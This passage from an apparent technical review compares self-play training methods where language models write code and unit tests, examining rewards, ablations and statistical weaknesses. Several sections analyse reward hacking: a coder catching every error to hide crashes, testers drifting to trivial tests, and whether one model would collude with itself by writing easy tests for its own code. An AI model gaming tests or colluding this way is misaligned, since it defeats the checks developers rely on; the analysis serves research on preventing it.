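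In an ablation, full ACE reached 34.8% accuracy on CodeContests, compared with 30.7% when a generator of random tests replaced the tester and 24.9% when the model's own tester was left untrained. This is weak evidence that training the tester helps. It is odd that the untrained tester did worse than random tests, and the 34.8% for full ACE doesn't match the 46.7% in the main results, which should come from the same model after the same number of rounds. The 34.8% is also lower than the main results give for the model before training.

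Huang and colleagues warn that the coder could learn to hide crashes by catching every error. Such a program gets a perfect crash score whatever it prints, and only the ground-truth tests guard against this.

Although the ACE paper describes a single model, the coder and the tester have separate adapters on a shared base. Huang and colleagues say this prevents interference between the roles, but they don't compare it with using one adapter for both.

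### CoSPlay: trusting the majority

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither trusted tests nor training. For each task, the model sketches several ways to solve the problem and lists how each could go wrong. It then writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Half of the test inputs target the listed weaknesses, and half are random valid inputs. The model works out each expected output four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three answers agree.

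CoSPlay runs every program on every test and then improves both sets for up to five rounds. In each round it:

- replaces programs that fail every test;
- replaces the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass, because a test with little support may match the bug of a few wrong programs;
- finds the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it;
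- replaces tests that every program passes or that no program passes.

At the end, CoSPlay selects the program that passes the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on new random inputs, groups the programs that return the same outputs, and usually picks one from the largest group.

Hu and colleagues arrive at the same condition as the CURE analysis, a positive μ. Rearranged, it gives the share of correct tests that selection needs:

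p_u > p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00)

If wrong programs pass 40% of correct tests and 10% of wrong tests, agreement can work even with a poor tester, because only about 14% of the tests need to be correct. But if the coder and tester misread the problem in the same way, wrong programs may pass nearly all the wrong tests. If they pass all of them (p_00 = 1) and still pass 40% of correct tests (p_01 = 0.4), more than 62.5% of the tests have to be correct.

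For example, 12 of the 16 programs for the duplicates task might sort the list, while four correctly keep the original order. One test expects 1, 2, 3 and another expects 3, 1, 2. Only four programs pass the correct test, so CoSPlay replaces it if no other test has fewer passes. If the wrong test has the most support, CoSPlay asks the model to revise the four correct programs until they pass it, so the largest group at the end consists of sorting programs. With 12 correct programs and four wrong ones, the same steps would remove the misreading. If all the programs sort the list and all the tests expect a sorted list, every program passes every test and CoSPlay stops immediately.

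Random inputs don't help break up the wrong majority. Hu and colleagues offer a proof that, given enough programs and inputs, the largest group will be the correct one if no wrong program returns any particular value too often across random inputs. But wrong programs can meet this condition and still agree with each other, as the sorting programs do. They return different lists for different inputs, but on each input they all return the same list.

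In practice, wrong programs usually disagree with one another. Hu and colleagues found that most wrong programs fell into groups of one or two, while correct programs formed larger groups. The difference was less clear on the hard CodeForces problems.

Hu and colleagues also recognise that a test no program passes may reveal a bug that all the programs share. CoSPlay nevertheless replaces such tests at the end of each round. When they kept these tests, the accuracy of the selected programs fell from 36.7% to 32.3%, and the share of correct tests fell from 78.7% to 38.9%. Most of the tests that no program passes are probably wrong, and CoSPlay has no way to identify the few correct ones.

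On four of the benchmarks used for CURE, all scored with trusted tests, CoSPlay raised the Best-of-16 accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.1% to 33.2%. The 7B model trained with CURE scored 32.9%, and adding CoSPlay raised its score to 38.6%. But on a smaller set of problems, the 7B model generated about 682,000 tokens per task with CoSPlay, compared with 24,000 for ordinary Best-of-16.

### Different testers for the same programs

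Hu and colleagues also used tests from several models to select among programs written by one coder, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of correct tests and the percentage of tasks where the selected program was correct, averaged over three samples of 200 problems.

| Tester | Correct tests, ordinary | Selection, ordinary | Correct tests, CoSPlay | Selection, CoSPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
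| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (also the coder) | 12.5 | 26.5 | 78.7 | 36.5 |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 22.1 | 29.7 | 77.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 36.6 | 33.3 | 82.7 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.8 | 36.0 | 74.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 74.0 | 40.0 | 79.5 | 38.8 |

With ordinary tests, every other model is a better tester for Qwen's programs than Qwen itself, but the other models' tests are also more often correct. The CoSPlay columns allow a fairer comparison because Qwen and Seed-Coder, which come from different developers and are similar in size, write correct tests about equally often. Their tests are also equally good for selecting programs, so a tester from another family has no visible advantage here once accuracy is similar.

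A higher share of correct tests doesn't always improve selection. CoSPlay raised the share of correct tests from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2, but selection became slightly worse. This may be due to chance, or CoSPlay may have replaced some difficult tests with easier ones.

This comparison can't detect the most serious shared blind spots, because selecting among candidate programs only helps when at least one is correct. If all 16 of Qwen's programs wrongly sort the list, a tester whose tests match the task can reject all of them, but its score in the table won't improve.

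## Code-A1: two models with opposed rewards

Code-A1 trains the coder and the tester as separate models. It rewards the coder for passing the generated tests and the tester for making programs fail them. Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, a different group from CURE's, released the system in March 2026. They argue that a tester should see the program it is testing, and that this is safe only if a different model wrote the program. They also trained a single-model baseline on the same tasks, which allows a fairly close comparison of one model with two.

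### One training step

Both models start from the same checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a family of language models for programming. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 9,688 hard problems from a dataset called KodCode-V1. Each problem asks for one Python function and comes with a reference solution. For each problem, a training step goes as follows:

1. The coder writes eight programs.
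2. The tester reads the task and one of the programs, then writes eight suites of five tests. It does this for every program, which makes 64 suites.
3. The training program runs the reference solution on every test input. A test is valid if the input causes no error, doesn't repeat an earlier test in the suite, and has the right expected output. If only the expected output is wrong, the training program replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test. It discards other invalid tests.
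4. Each program runs on the tests written for it, and on stored tests that earlier programs for the same task failed.
5. GRPO updates both models. The coder learns from its eight programs. The tester learns from the eight suites for just one program, the one whose suites earned the most varied rewards, so both models train on the same number of responses.

The tester's prompt labels every program "Buggy Code", even though some are correct, and asks for inputs that expose where the program is too simple for the task.

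For the product task and the wrong program that multiplies the two largest numbers, the tester might write this suite:

| Input list | Tester's expected output | Output after the check | Valid? | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7 | 21 | 21 | yes | returns 21, passes |
| 5, 5 | 25 | 25 | yes | returns 25, passes |
| 0, 4, 6 | 24 | 24 | yes | returns 24, passes |
| −10, −9, 1, 2 | 90 | 90 | yes | returns 2, fails |
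| −8, −5, 3 | −15 | 40 | no | returns −15, fails |

In the last test, the tester made the same mistake as the coder. The reference solution corrects the expected output to 40, so the test catches the bug.

Every expected output comes from the reference solution, so a correct program passes every test as long as the reference is right and each input has only one acceptable output. The tests can therefore be uninformative (J = 0, where J is Rad and colleagues' measure of a checker's quality) but cannot favour wrong programs (J below 0). The reference solution would give the same protection with one model.

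The reference solutions may contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe the tests in KodCode-V1 as human-annotated, but *SecPI* (2026), which also uses the dataset, describes it as fully synthetic, and *CodeScaler* (2026) describes its tests as automatically generated. Another language model therefore seems to have written most of the trusted material in Code-A1.

### The store of past failures

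Wang and colleagues call their store of failed tests the Mistake Book. It keeps a list of tests for each task and a counter for each test. The counter goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes it, and the test leaves the store when its counter reaches zero.

The store is meant to keep the coder from repeating old bugs. If the tester switches from negative numbers to another weakness, the stored tests still check the coder's handling of them. A task has no stored failures the first time it comes up, so the store has no effect until the second of the three passes through the data, which begins at step 38 of 111.

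With the 1.5B models, removing the store lowered the coder's average score from 56.95% to 55.78%, while the tester's score barely changed. The coder's drop is slightly larger than the 1.07 points by which the two-model system beats the single-model baseline at this size.

### How the rewards work

Let V be the share of valid tests in a suite, P the share of the new tests that a program passes, and H the share of stored tests it passes. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much the tester's reward depends on writing valid tests versus making programs fail. The main experiments use α = 0.5.

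If the task has no stored failures, the rewards are

coder: R_C = P

tester: R_T = αV + (1 − α)(1 − P)

If it has some, they are

coder: R_C = (H + P)/2

tester: R_T = αV + (1 − α)(H − P + 1)/2

For the tester, P is the pass rate on one suite. For the coder, it is the average over all eight suites written for the program.

Of the five tests in the suite above, four are valid and the program passes three, so V = 0.8 and P = 0.6. With no stored failures, the tester's reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the other seven suites have the same pass rate, the coder's reward is also 0.6.

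GRPO appears to cancel the part of the stored-failures formula that is meant to reward the tester for writing tests harder than the stored ones. H is the same for all eight suites written for a program, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. The formula then only halves the weight on failed tests and leaves the weight on valid tests unchanged.

This makes easy tests more attractive. With no stored failures, each test in a suite of five can add 0.1 to the tester's reward for having the right expected output, and another 0.1 if the program fails it. An easy test with the right output is worth 0.1. A hard test is worth more on average only if the chance that its output is right and the chance that the program fails it add up to more than 1. With stored failures, a failed test adds only 0.05. A tester that gets the output right on half of its hard tests then earns no more from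 them than from easy ones, even if the program fails them all.

Wang and colleagues tested different values of α on the 1.5B models. With α = 1, the tester's reward depends only on validity, and the tester wrote trivial tests even though it was a separate model. With α = 0, training became unstable and the tester's overall score was 3.94, compared with 7.14 for α = 0.5.

### Would one model collude with itself?

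The reward formulas show whether easy tests would gain a single model more as coder than they cost it as tester. With no stored failures and α = 0.5, the two rewards add up to

R_C + R_T = P + 0.5V + 0.5(1 − P) = 0.5 + 0.5V + 0.5P

The sum of the two rewards rises with P. Suppose the tester replaces its negative numbers with easy positive ones, so that P rises from 0.6 to 1 while V stays at 0.8. The tester's reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If all eight suites become easier in this way, the coder's reward rises from 0.6 to 1. The sum then rises from 1.2 to 1.4, so training a model to maximize it would favor the easy tests.

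For a general α, the sum is (1 − α) + αV + αP. The rewards fully oppose each other only when α = 0, since every gain for the coder is then an equal loss for the tester. With any larger α, easier tests increase the sum. With stored failures and α = 0.5, the same change in P lowers the tester's reward by 0.1 and raises the coder's by 0.2.

But GRPO credits each response only with its own reward, so it doesn't train a model on the sum unless someone designs the rewards that way. Consider a group of two suites, a hard one and an easy one, for the same wrong program:

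| Suite | Tester's own reward | Advantage | Sum of both rewards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (V = 0.8, P = 0.6) | 0.6 | +1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Easy (V = 0.8, P = 1) | 0.4 | −1 | 1.4 | +1 |

If each test suite receives only the tester's reward, the update makes easy suites less likely. An easy suite may raise the coder's reward, but that reinforces the program, not the suite. If each suite instead receives the sum of both rewards, the update makes easy suites more likely. Both results hold whether or not the two roles share weights.

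The coder's reward in Code-A1 also averages over eight suites, so making one suite easy raises the reward by only 0.05. Adding this averaged reward to the tester's reward wouldn't encourage collusion within a group, because all eight suites for a program would receive the same addition, which would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average. To create the incentive in the table, a developer would have to credit each suite with the program's results on that suite.

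Sharing weights could still affect the tests indirectly. An update that improves the model's code also changes how it reads code and writes tests, which could make the tests better or worse. Training against any white-box tester also rewards the coder for programs whose bugs are hard to spot, because the tester writes weaker tests for them. A shared model might learn this more easily because it is trained in both roles, but separate models have the same incentive.

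Wang and colleagues do not report any run in which a model colluded with itself, and their appendices contain no measurement of collusion. In their single-model baseline, they hid the candidate code from the tester to prevent collusion, so the baseline could not show whether it would have happened without that restriction.

### Scores with one model and two

In the single-model baseline, which Wang and colleagues call Self-Play, one model writes eight programs and eight test suites for each task. The model sees only the task description when it writes tests, and every program runs on every suite. The reference check, the Mistake Book and the rewards otherwise follow Code-A1, including α = 0.5.

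The table shows the average percentage of correct programs on three Python benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The third column gives the result of training only a coder, using the tests supplied with KodCode.

| Model size | Before training | Coder only, dataset tests | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
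| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Two models did better than one at every size, by 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points. They also scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons on individual benchmarks, all except MBPP+ at 1.5B. But most of the improvement over the untrained model doesn't require a second model. At 1.5B, for example, training one model added 4.67 points and switching to two added another 1.07.

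Wang and colleagues evaluated the testers on a tenth of the problems in UnLeakedTestBench, a benchmark for unit-test generation. They measured the percentage of correct tests and the mutation score, which is the percentage of deliberately broken programs that the tests catch. Multiplying the two gives a combined score. These are the results with five sampled responses:

| Model size | Correct tests, one model | Correct tests, two models | Mutation score, one model | Mutation score, two models | Combined, one model | Combined, two models |
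|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.39 | 27.05 | 28.91 | 26.41 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| 3B | 29.64 | 30.86 | 50.92 | 49.56 | 15.09 | 15.29 |
| 7B | 35.13 | 37.15 | 55.57 | 53.14 | 19.52 | 19.74 |

The combined scores are nearly equal, but their two parts differ. The separate tester writes correct tests more often, but the shared model's tests catch more broken programs at every size. This is surprising, because only the separate tester was trained with the code visible, which was supposed to teach it to target bugs. The pattern also holds with two sampled responses, but with one response the separate tester has the higher mutation score at 1.5B and 7B.

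### Separating the two changes

The main comparison changes both the number of models and the tester's input. In an ablation with the 1.5B models, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Code-A1 whose tester receives only the task description, which helps separate the two changes. The table gives the coder's average score and then the tester's combined score.

| | Tester sees only the task | Tester sees the code |
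|---|---|---|
| One model | 55.88 and 6.76 | not tried |
| Two models | 55.00 and 5.59 | 56.95 and 7.14 |

When the tester could not see the code, two models did worse than one, by 0.88 points for the coder and 1.17 for the tester. Showing the code to the separate tester raised the coder's score by 1.95 points and the tester's by 1.55. Code-A1 therefore beats the baseline only when the tester can see the code, and these results show no benefit from separation itself.

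Wang and colleagues agree that access to the code explains the gain. Their case for two models is that a single model couldn't use this access without colluding. This claim depends entirely on the result missing from the empty cell. If seeing the code helped a shared model as much as it helped the separate tester, the scores in that cell would be about 57.8 and 8.3, the best in the table. If the model learned to write trivial tests for its own code, the scores could be much lower.

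The missing experiment would be easy to set up. One model would read its own programs, write tests for them and earn separate rewards for each role, with everything else as in Code-A1. A second run could also credit each test suite with the coder's gains, to see what collusion looks like when the rewards encourage it. Repeating both runs with two models would show whether any collusion came from the incentive or the shared weights.

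The black-box comparison in the left column isn't perfectly controlled either:

- The separate tester had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to teach it the test format. Wang and colleagues describe no such stage for the shared model. The fine-tuning data they describe pairs the dataset's tests with programs that fail them. If the black-box tester started from this data, it learned to write tests with the code in view and then had to work without it.
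- In the baseline, all eight programs run on the same suites. Code-A1 generates suites separately for each program. If the black-box version does this too, one program may get easier tests than another by chance, which adds noise to the coder's advantages.
- The two separate models have twice as many trainable weights in total, and each trains on half as many samples as the shared model.

The first two differences could make separation look worse than it is, while the extra capacity could make it look better.

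Each coder's score is an average over 32 responses per problem, but Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. The 0.33-point gap at 7B could easily disappear in a second training run. About two thirds of the 1.95-point gain from showing the code comes from HumanEval+, where the score rose from 68.66% to 72.69%.

One example in the Code-A1 paper shows how a targeted test can help. The task is to find all unique sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program sometimes returns the same set twice, but it passes all the tests from the dataset. After training, the tester wrote the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with target 0, which exposes the bug. *CodeScaler* notes that KodCode requires its tests to reach every branch of the code, but that didn't help here, since tests can reach every branch of a correct program without including an input on which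 a different program fails. However, the task description forbids duplicates, so a tester could also have thought of this input without seeing the code.

### The comparison with CURE

Wang and colleagues also compared Code-A1 with the single-model system *CURE*. The 3B Code-A1 models beat the 7B CURE model on code (66.15% against 64.33%) and on the combined test score (15.29 against 10.95). The 7B Code-A1 models also beat the 14B CURE model on code (70.72% against 68.05%) and tests (19.74 against 17.14).

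Wang and colleagues caution that Code-A1 starts from models specialised in programming, while these CURE models start from general-purpose ones. This difference is large enough to explain the result on code at 7B, because Code-A1's 7B base model already scores 68.35% before reinforcement learning, more than the 14B CURE model scores after it.

Despite this caution, they conclude that the results fit their view that separate models have a fundamental advantage. But their single-model baseline also beats larger CURE models, so two models aren't needed to beat CURE in these comparisons. The 3B baseline scores 64.67% on code and 15.09 on tests, above the 7B CURE model on both. The 7B baseline scores 70.39% and 19.52, above the 14B CURE model on both.

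The smallest Code-A1 models did worse than the 4B CURE model, which starts from a model that reasons at length before answering. The gap was small on code (56.95% against 58.29%) but large on tests (7.14 against 21.30). Wang and colleagues attribute the gap on tests to CURE's longer reasoning. A tester has to work out the expected output without running any code, so reasoning plausibly helps more with tests than with programs.

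### Generated tests as a fixed training set

To measure test quality more directly, Wang and colleagues collected tests from several testers and used each collection as a fixed set for training a new 1.5B coder. This removes the interaction between the models, because the tests no longer change as the coder improves.

| Source of the fixed tests | Coder's average score |
|---|---|
| Tester before training | 55.40 |
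| Tester after supervised fine-tuning only | 56.22 |
| Tests supplied with the dataset | 56.23 |
| Tester trained with Code-A1 | 56.75 |

Tests from the trained tester gave slightly better results than the tests supplied with the KodCode dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that such tests can replace expensive human annotation. Since KodCode's tests seem to be synthetic, a more cautious conclusion is that Code-A1's tests are about as useful for training as those from an existing automatic pipeline.

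The fixed tests also produced a coder almost as good as the one from the full Code-A1 system, which scored 56.95%. A fully trained tester keeps most of its value to a coder even if it never adapts to that coder's mistakes, as the CURE experiment with a finished tester also suggested.

All four test sources gave most of the possible improvement. Even tests from the untrained tester raised the coder's score from 51.21% before training to 55.40%. Wang and colleagues didn't include tests from their single-model baseline. Adding them would show whether a shared model's tests, which catch more broken programs but are less often correct, are better or worse for training.

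### UTRL: two models trained in turn

Two other systems, both from ICLR 2026 papers, set a tester against a coder. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) present one of them, UTRL, in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. UTRL trains two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, and the tester is given only the task description. Training alternates between the tester, which trains against programs from the current coder, and the coder, which then trains on tests from the updated tester.

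The tester writes a whole suite at once, and UTRL checks each test against a reference solution. One part of the tester's reward is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one valid test. (The printed equation counts programs that pass at least one valid test, but the text and a worked example make clear that it should count those that fail one.) The other part is the share of tests that are valid, with a penalty for too few tests. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes.

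If four of six programs fail at least one valid test, the first part of the tester's reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. Writing easier tests lowers this number. The coder's weights don't change during the tester's turn, and no part of the tester's reward comes from the coder's success, so UTRL gives the tester no incentive to collude.

The alternation made the tester's job harder, as intended. This part of the tester's reward was 0.626 by the end of its first turn. It dropped to 0.375 after the coder trained on the tester's tests, and further training raised it to 0.447. A third round brought no notable improvement. The final coder solved 15.3% of 945 competition problems, close to the 15.9% solved by a coder trained on ground-truth tests.

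Lee and colleagues report no single-model version of UTRL. Their closest comparison is with the 7B CURE model, and unlike the comparison in the Code-A1 paper, it uses the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also trained on about the same number of CodeContests problems as CURE. They then used tests from each system to choose among 32 programs by another model. The chosen programs were correct more often with UTRL's tests:

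| Model that wrote the programs | Chosen with CURE's tests | Chosen with UTRL's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.7% | 15.9% |

These gaps are larger than any difference in coding scores between Code-A1 and its single-model baseline, but they come from comparing two quite different systems. CURE rewards individual tests, while UTRL rewards a whole suite for catching as many wrong programs as possible, which encourages the tester to cover different bugs. UTRL also learns from reference solutions and CURE from ground-truth tests. Any of these differences could explain the result. A one-model version of UTRL would need only a single copy of Qwen3-4B that alternates between writing code and writing tests.

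The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that adversarial training of this kind still depends on a reference solution. UTRL needs no ground-truth tests, but it counts a test towards a reward only if a reference solution confirms it.

### ATGen: a tester trained against an unchanging coder

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the tester, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion weights. The tester reads the task and a wrong program, then writes one test. Its reward has three equal parts: one for giving the same expected output as a reference solution, one for making the wrong program fail, and one for following the required format. The tester can earn the second part only if it earns the first.

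The opponent is GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that ATGen does not train. When the tester catches a bug, ATGen samples more programs from GPT-4o-mini and looks for one that passes the tester's current test but fails the ground-truth tests. This program replaces the old one in the training data. ATGen only selects bugs that the tester currently misses and doesn't teach the opponent to write subtler ones. With up to ten attempts, it found such a program in just 17.1% of cases.

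The 7B tester caught the bug with a correct test 14.37% of the time before training. Training on a fixed set of wrong programs raised this to 34.02%, and selecting harder programs raised it to 36.99%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require an opponent that adapts, and a white-box tester can improve a great deal without a coder learning alongside it. No version of ATGen uses one model for both roles, so these results don't show whether sharing weights helps or hurts.

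Li and colleagues also found a trade-off that helps explain a result from Code-A1. When they rewarded the tester for finding inputs that break the program, whether or not it gave the right expected output, the share of such inputs rose from about 47% to 63%, but the share of tests with the right expected output fell from about 66% to 45%. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases whose outputs are hard to work out.

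Code-A1 can still use such inputs, because the reference solution supplies the right output before the coder sees the result. In one ablation at 1.5B, the tester wrote only inputs, and the reference solution supplied every output. The coder's score fell only from 56.95% to 56.59%, but the tester's combined score fell from 7.14 to 2.43. When a reference solution is available, a tester can be useful for training a coder even if it is poor at writing complete tests. A tester that will later work without a reference solution also needs training in predicting outputs.

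## AT-GRPO: one coder and tester workflow trained both ways

When Wang and colleagues moved from one model to two in the Code-A1 experiments, they also changed what the tester could see. Zhao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in Stronger-MAS, presented at ICLR 2026. They trained the same coder and tester workflow once with a shared policy and once with separate policies, using the same starting Qwen3 model, prompts and rewards. The separate policies produced slightly better programs, but the published tables don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

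### A loop that ends in agreement

For each task, the coder writes a program and the tester writes one test, both from the task description alone. The training software then runs the program on the test. If the output matches the expected output, the loop ends. Otherwise, each role gets another turn and sees the input, the expected output and what the program returned. The coder's prompt tells it to fix the program if the test is right and keep it if the test is wrong. The tester's prompt tells it to check its test and correct any mistake. The loop lasts at most four turns.

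PettingLLMs' *Core Architecture*, part of the documentation for the software Zhao and colleagues released, describes a different order, in which the tester reads the program before writing its first test. The paper's prompts show the tester only the program's output, not its code. This discrepancy shouldn't favour either the shared or the separate version, since both use the same workflow.

The coder and tester can agree, and so end the loop, while the program is still wrong. Suppose the coder solves the product task by multiplying the two largest numbers. If the tester writes the input 2, 3, 7 and expects 21, the wrong program passes and the loop ends. The same happens if the tester writes −10, −9, 1, 2 and wrongly expects 2. If the tester correctly expects 90, the program fails the test and both roles review their work. The coder may then fix its program, but the tester may also change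 the expected output to 2.

Zhao and colleagues found that the loop needed fewer turns as training went on, and they take this as evidence that the roles collaborate more efficiently. But easier tests would also shorten the loop, since a program is more likely to pass them the first time.

A tester can help even if it has the same weights as the coder. Before training, the 8B model solved 22.8% of LiveCodeBench problems when it wrote a single program. Its score fell to 7.8% when it repeatedly revised its own program without any tests, but rose to 28.0% when the same frozen model acted as both coder and tester in the loop. Running a program on a test gives the model information that rereading the program doesn't.

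### Grouping by role and turn

GRPO compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt. This is simple in the first turn, but later prompts contain the earlier program, the test and the result, so they differ between runs. If the training program runs the whole loop four times for one task, the coder may need to correct a single line in the second turn of one run and start again in another. Comparing the rewards from those turns would mostly measure how good the first attempts were. Giving each prompt its own group doesn't work either, because a lone response's reward always equals its group's average, which makes its advantage zero.

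AT-GRPO, short for agent- and turn-wise GRPO, branches at every turn instead:

1. The coder writes four programs from the same prompt, and GRPO compares them with each other.
2. The training program keeps the program with the highest reward.
3. The tester writes four tests from one prompt, GRPO compares those, and the training program keeps the best one.
4. If the kept program fails the kept test, both go into the prompts for the next turn.

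A loop that lasts all four turns therefore produces 32 responses in eight groups of four. A shared policy learns from all eight groups, while separate policies each learn from four of the groups.

Choosing the best program in step 2 relies on ground-truth tests, which aren't available when the model is in use. In the evaluation, each role writes one response per turn, so later turns often start from worse attempts than in training.

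Grouping made a large difference for the 8B model. After training with ordinary GRPO, the workflow scored lower on all three code benchmarks than it had before training. On CodeContests, its score fell from 17.6% to 10.3%, while AT-GRPO with a shared policy raised it to 18.1%. For the 1.7B model, ordinary GRPO and AT-GRPO with a shared policy gave nearly identical scores on code. If shared and separate policies had been compared using only ordinary GRPO at 8B, a problem with grouping could have looked like a problem with sharing.

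### Paying for valid tests

Each role's reward is the sum of a team reward and a local reward. The team reward is the program's pass rate on ground-truth tests. The coder's local reward is mostly the same pass rate, with small additions for code that compiles and runs. The tester's local reward is the share of its tests that a reference solution passes.

The tester therefore earns its local reward for writing valid tests, whether or not they catch any errors. The team reward doesn't encourage it to catch errors either. In the algorithm as Zhao and colleagues print it, the coder's program is already fixed when the tester's four candidates receive their rewards, so the team reward is the same for all four and cancels when GRPO subtracts the average.

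Suppose the coder's program for the product task passes 60% of the ground-truth tests, and the tester writes these four candidates:

| Test | Reference solution | Team reward | Local reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7 → 21 | passes | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | +1 |
| −10, −9, 1, 2 → 90 | passes | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | +1 |
| 2, 3, 7 → 14 | fails | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |
| −10, −9, 1, 2 → 2 | fails | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |

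The easy test gets the same reward as the one that exposes the bug. If the tester makes more mistakes on lists with negative numbers, it gets a higher average reward by avoiding such lists. An implementation that paired each test with a different program would give the tests different team rewards, but the differences would depend on the programs, not the tests.

An appendix to the paper also lists a term for the tester's mutation score, which would reward tests that catch deliberately broken programs. It is unclear whether Zhao and colleagues used this term. The weights in the appendix add up to 1.8, but the formula requires a total of 1. The main text doesn't mention the term, and the reward code documented in PettingLLMs leaves it out.

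As in CURE, the coder's reward doesn't depend on the generated tests, so a shared policy can't raise that reward by writing easy tests for its own code. The experiment can therefore show whether the two roles learn better with separate weights, but not whether separate weights prevent this kind of self-collusion.

### Scores with shared and separate policies

Zhao and colleagues trained the 1.7B model on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks, and the 8B model on CodeContests. Each training run lasted 150 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The column for a coder trained alone shows results for a model that learned with GRPO to write a single program, without a tester.

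| Model and benchmark | Coder trained alone | Untrained workflow | Shared policy | Separate policies | Gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, LiveCodeBench | 18.8 | 19.0 | 20.9 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| 1.7B, APPS | 17.0 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.7B, CodeContests | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| 8B, LiveCodeBench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.28 | 33.10 | 2.8 |
| 8B, APPS | 37.0 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
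| 8B, CodeContests | 12.12 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0 |

Separate policies did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. The average gain from separation is 2.37 points at 1.7B and 1.17 at 8B. Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of 3.05 points at 1.7B, which matches the average for LiveCodeBench and CodeContests without APPS. The abstract's larger gains for code, 3.87 to 7.62 points, are those of the separate-policy workflow over a coder trained alone, so they include the benefit of having a tester.

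At 1.7B, training the shared policy added an average of 1.37 points to the untrained workflow, and using separate policies added another 2.37. In Code-A1, by contrast, most of the improvement came from training one model, and two models did slightly worse than one in the black-box ablation.

At both model sizes, the gain from using separate policies is smallest on the benchmark from the same collection as the training problems (APPS at 1.7B and CodeContests at 8B). Separate policies may carry over better to unfamiliar problems, but this pattern is based on only six numbers and could easily be due to chance.

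### How much could be chance

Most of the CodeContests scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 165. On a set of that size, the 1.7B shared policy would have solved eight problems and the separate policies 13. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, only slightly less than the 3-point gain.

Both versions attempted the same problems, so their results aren't independent. This could make the comparison more precise, but a difference of five problems would still be weak evidence. Suppose the separate policies solved everything that the shared policy solved, plus five more. If either version had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five, the same version would solve all five one time in 16. The evidence is weaker still if the shared policy solved any problems that the separate ones missed.

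The 8B model's LiveCodeBench scores of 30.28% and 33.1% may also differ by only five problems. They fit 53 and 58 correct answers out of 175, although some of the other LiveCodeBench scores don't fit a set of that size. With 175 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, again assuming the results are independent.

These calculations account for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs. The paper's result tables contain no repeated runs or error bars. The three benchmarks at each model size test the same pair of trained models, so the six comparisons come from only two pairs.

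According to PettingLLMs' *Benchmark Results*, all improvements are statistically significant (p < 0.01), with three training runs and 200 test examples per task, and the paper includes standard errors. But the paper's tables contain no standard errors, and the scores don't fit the description. Three runs on 200 problems would give 600 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 600 rounds to 12.12%, one of the scores. Twenty correct answers out of 165 would.

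PettingLLMs' *Ablation Studies* repeats the LiveCodeBench scores of 20.9% and 24.0% for the 1.7B model, but it isn't reliable as a second source. It lists 2,000 training iterations and a team reward weight of 0.7 for the 24.0% score, whereas the paper reports 150 steps and a weight of 1.

### The missing score for the tester

Zhao and colleagues evaluate only the final program. They don't report how often the generated tests were correct or what share of broken programs the tests caught. The gain from separate policies could therefore come from a better coder, a better tester or better use of the feedback between them.

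An experimenter could separate these by having each coder write programs once, without revision, and scoring them on trusted tests. Running each tester's tests on a fixed set of right and wrong programs would measure the testers. The experimenter could also mix the trained models, pairing the separately trained coder with the shared policy as tester, and the shared policy as coder with the separately trained tester.

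The paper does show one task before and after training. The task is to take every pair of positions in a list, multiply the greatest common divisor of the two numbers by the greatest common divisor of their positions, and add up the results. Before training, the tester either left out the expected output or gave it in the wrong format. After training, it correctly gave 77 for the list 3, 6, 2, 1, 4. But the badly formatted test had the same list and answer. The tester had already worked out the right answer and needed to learn the format. Learning the format is useful, but it doesn't show that the tester got better at finding bugs.

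### Do overlapping roles favour sharing?

Zhao and colleagues also trained a mathematics workflow. A reasoner solves a problem in words, a tool-user solves it by writing a Python program, and they revise their work until their answers agree. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

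| Benchmark | Shared, 1.7B | Separate, 1.7B | Shared, 8B | Separate, 8B |
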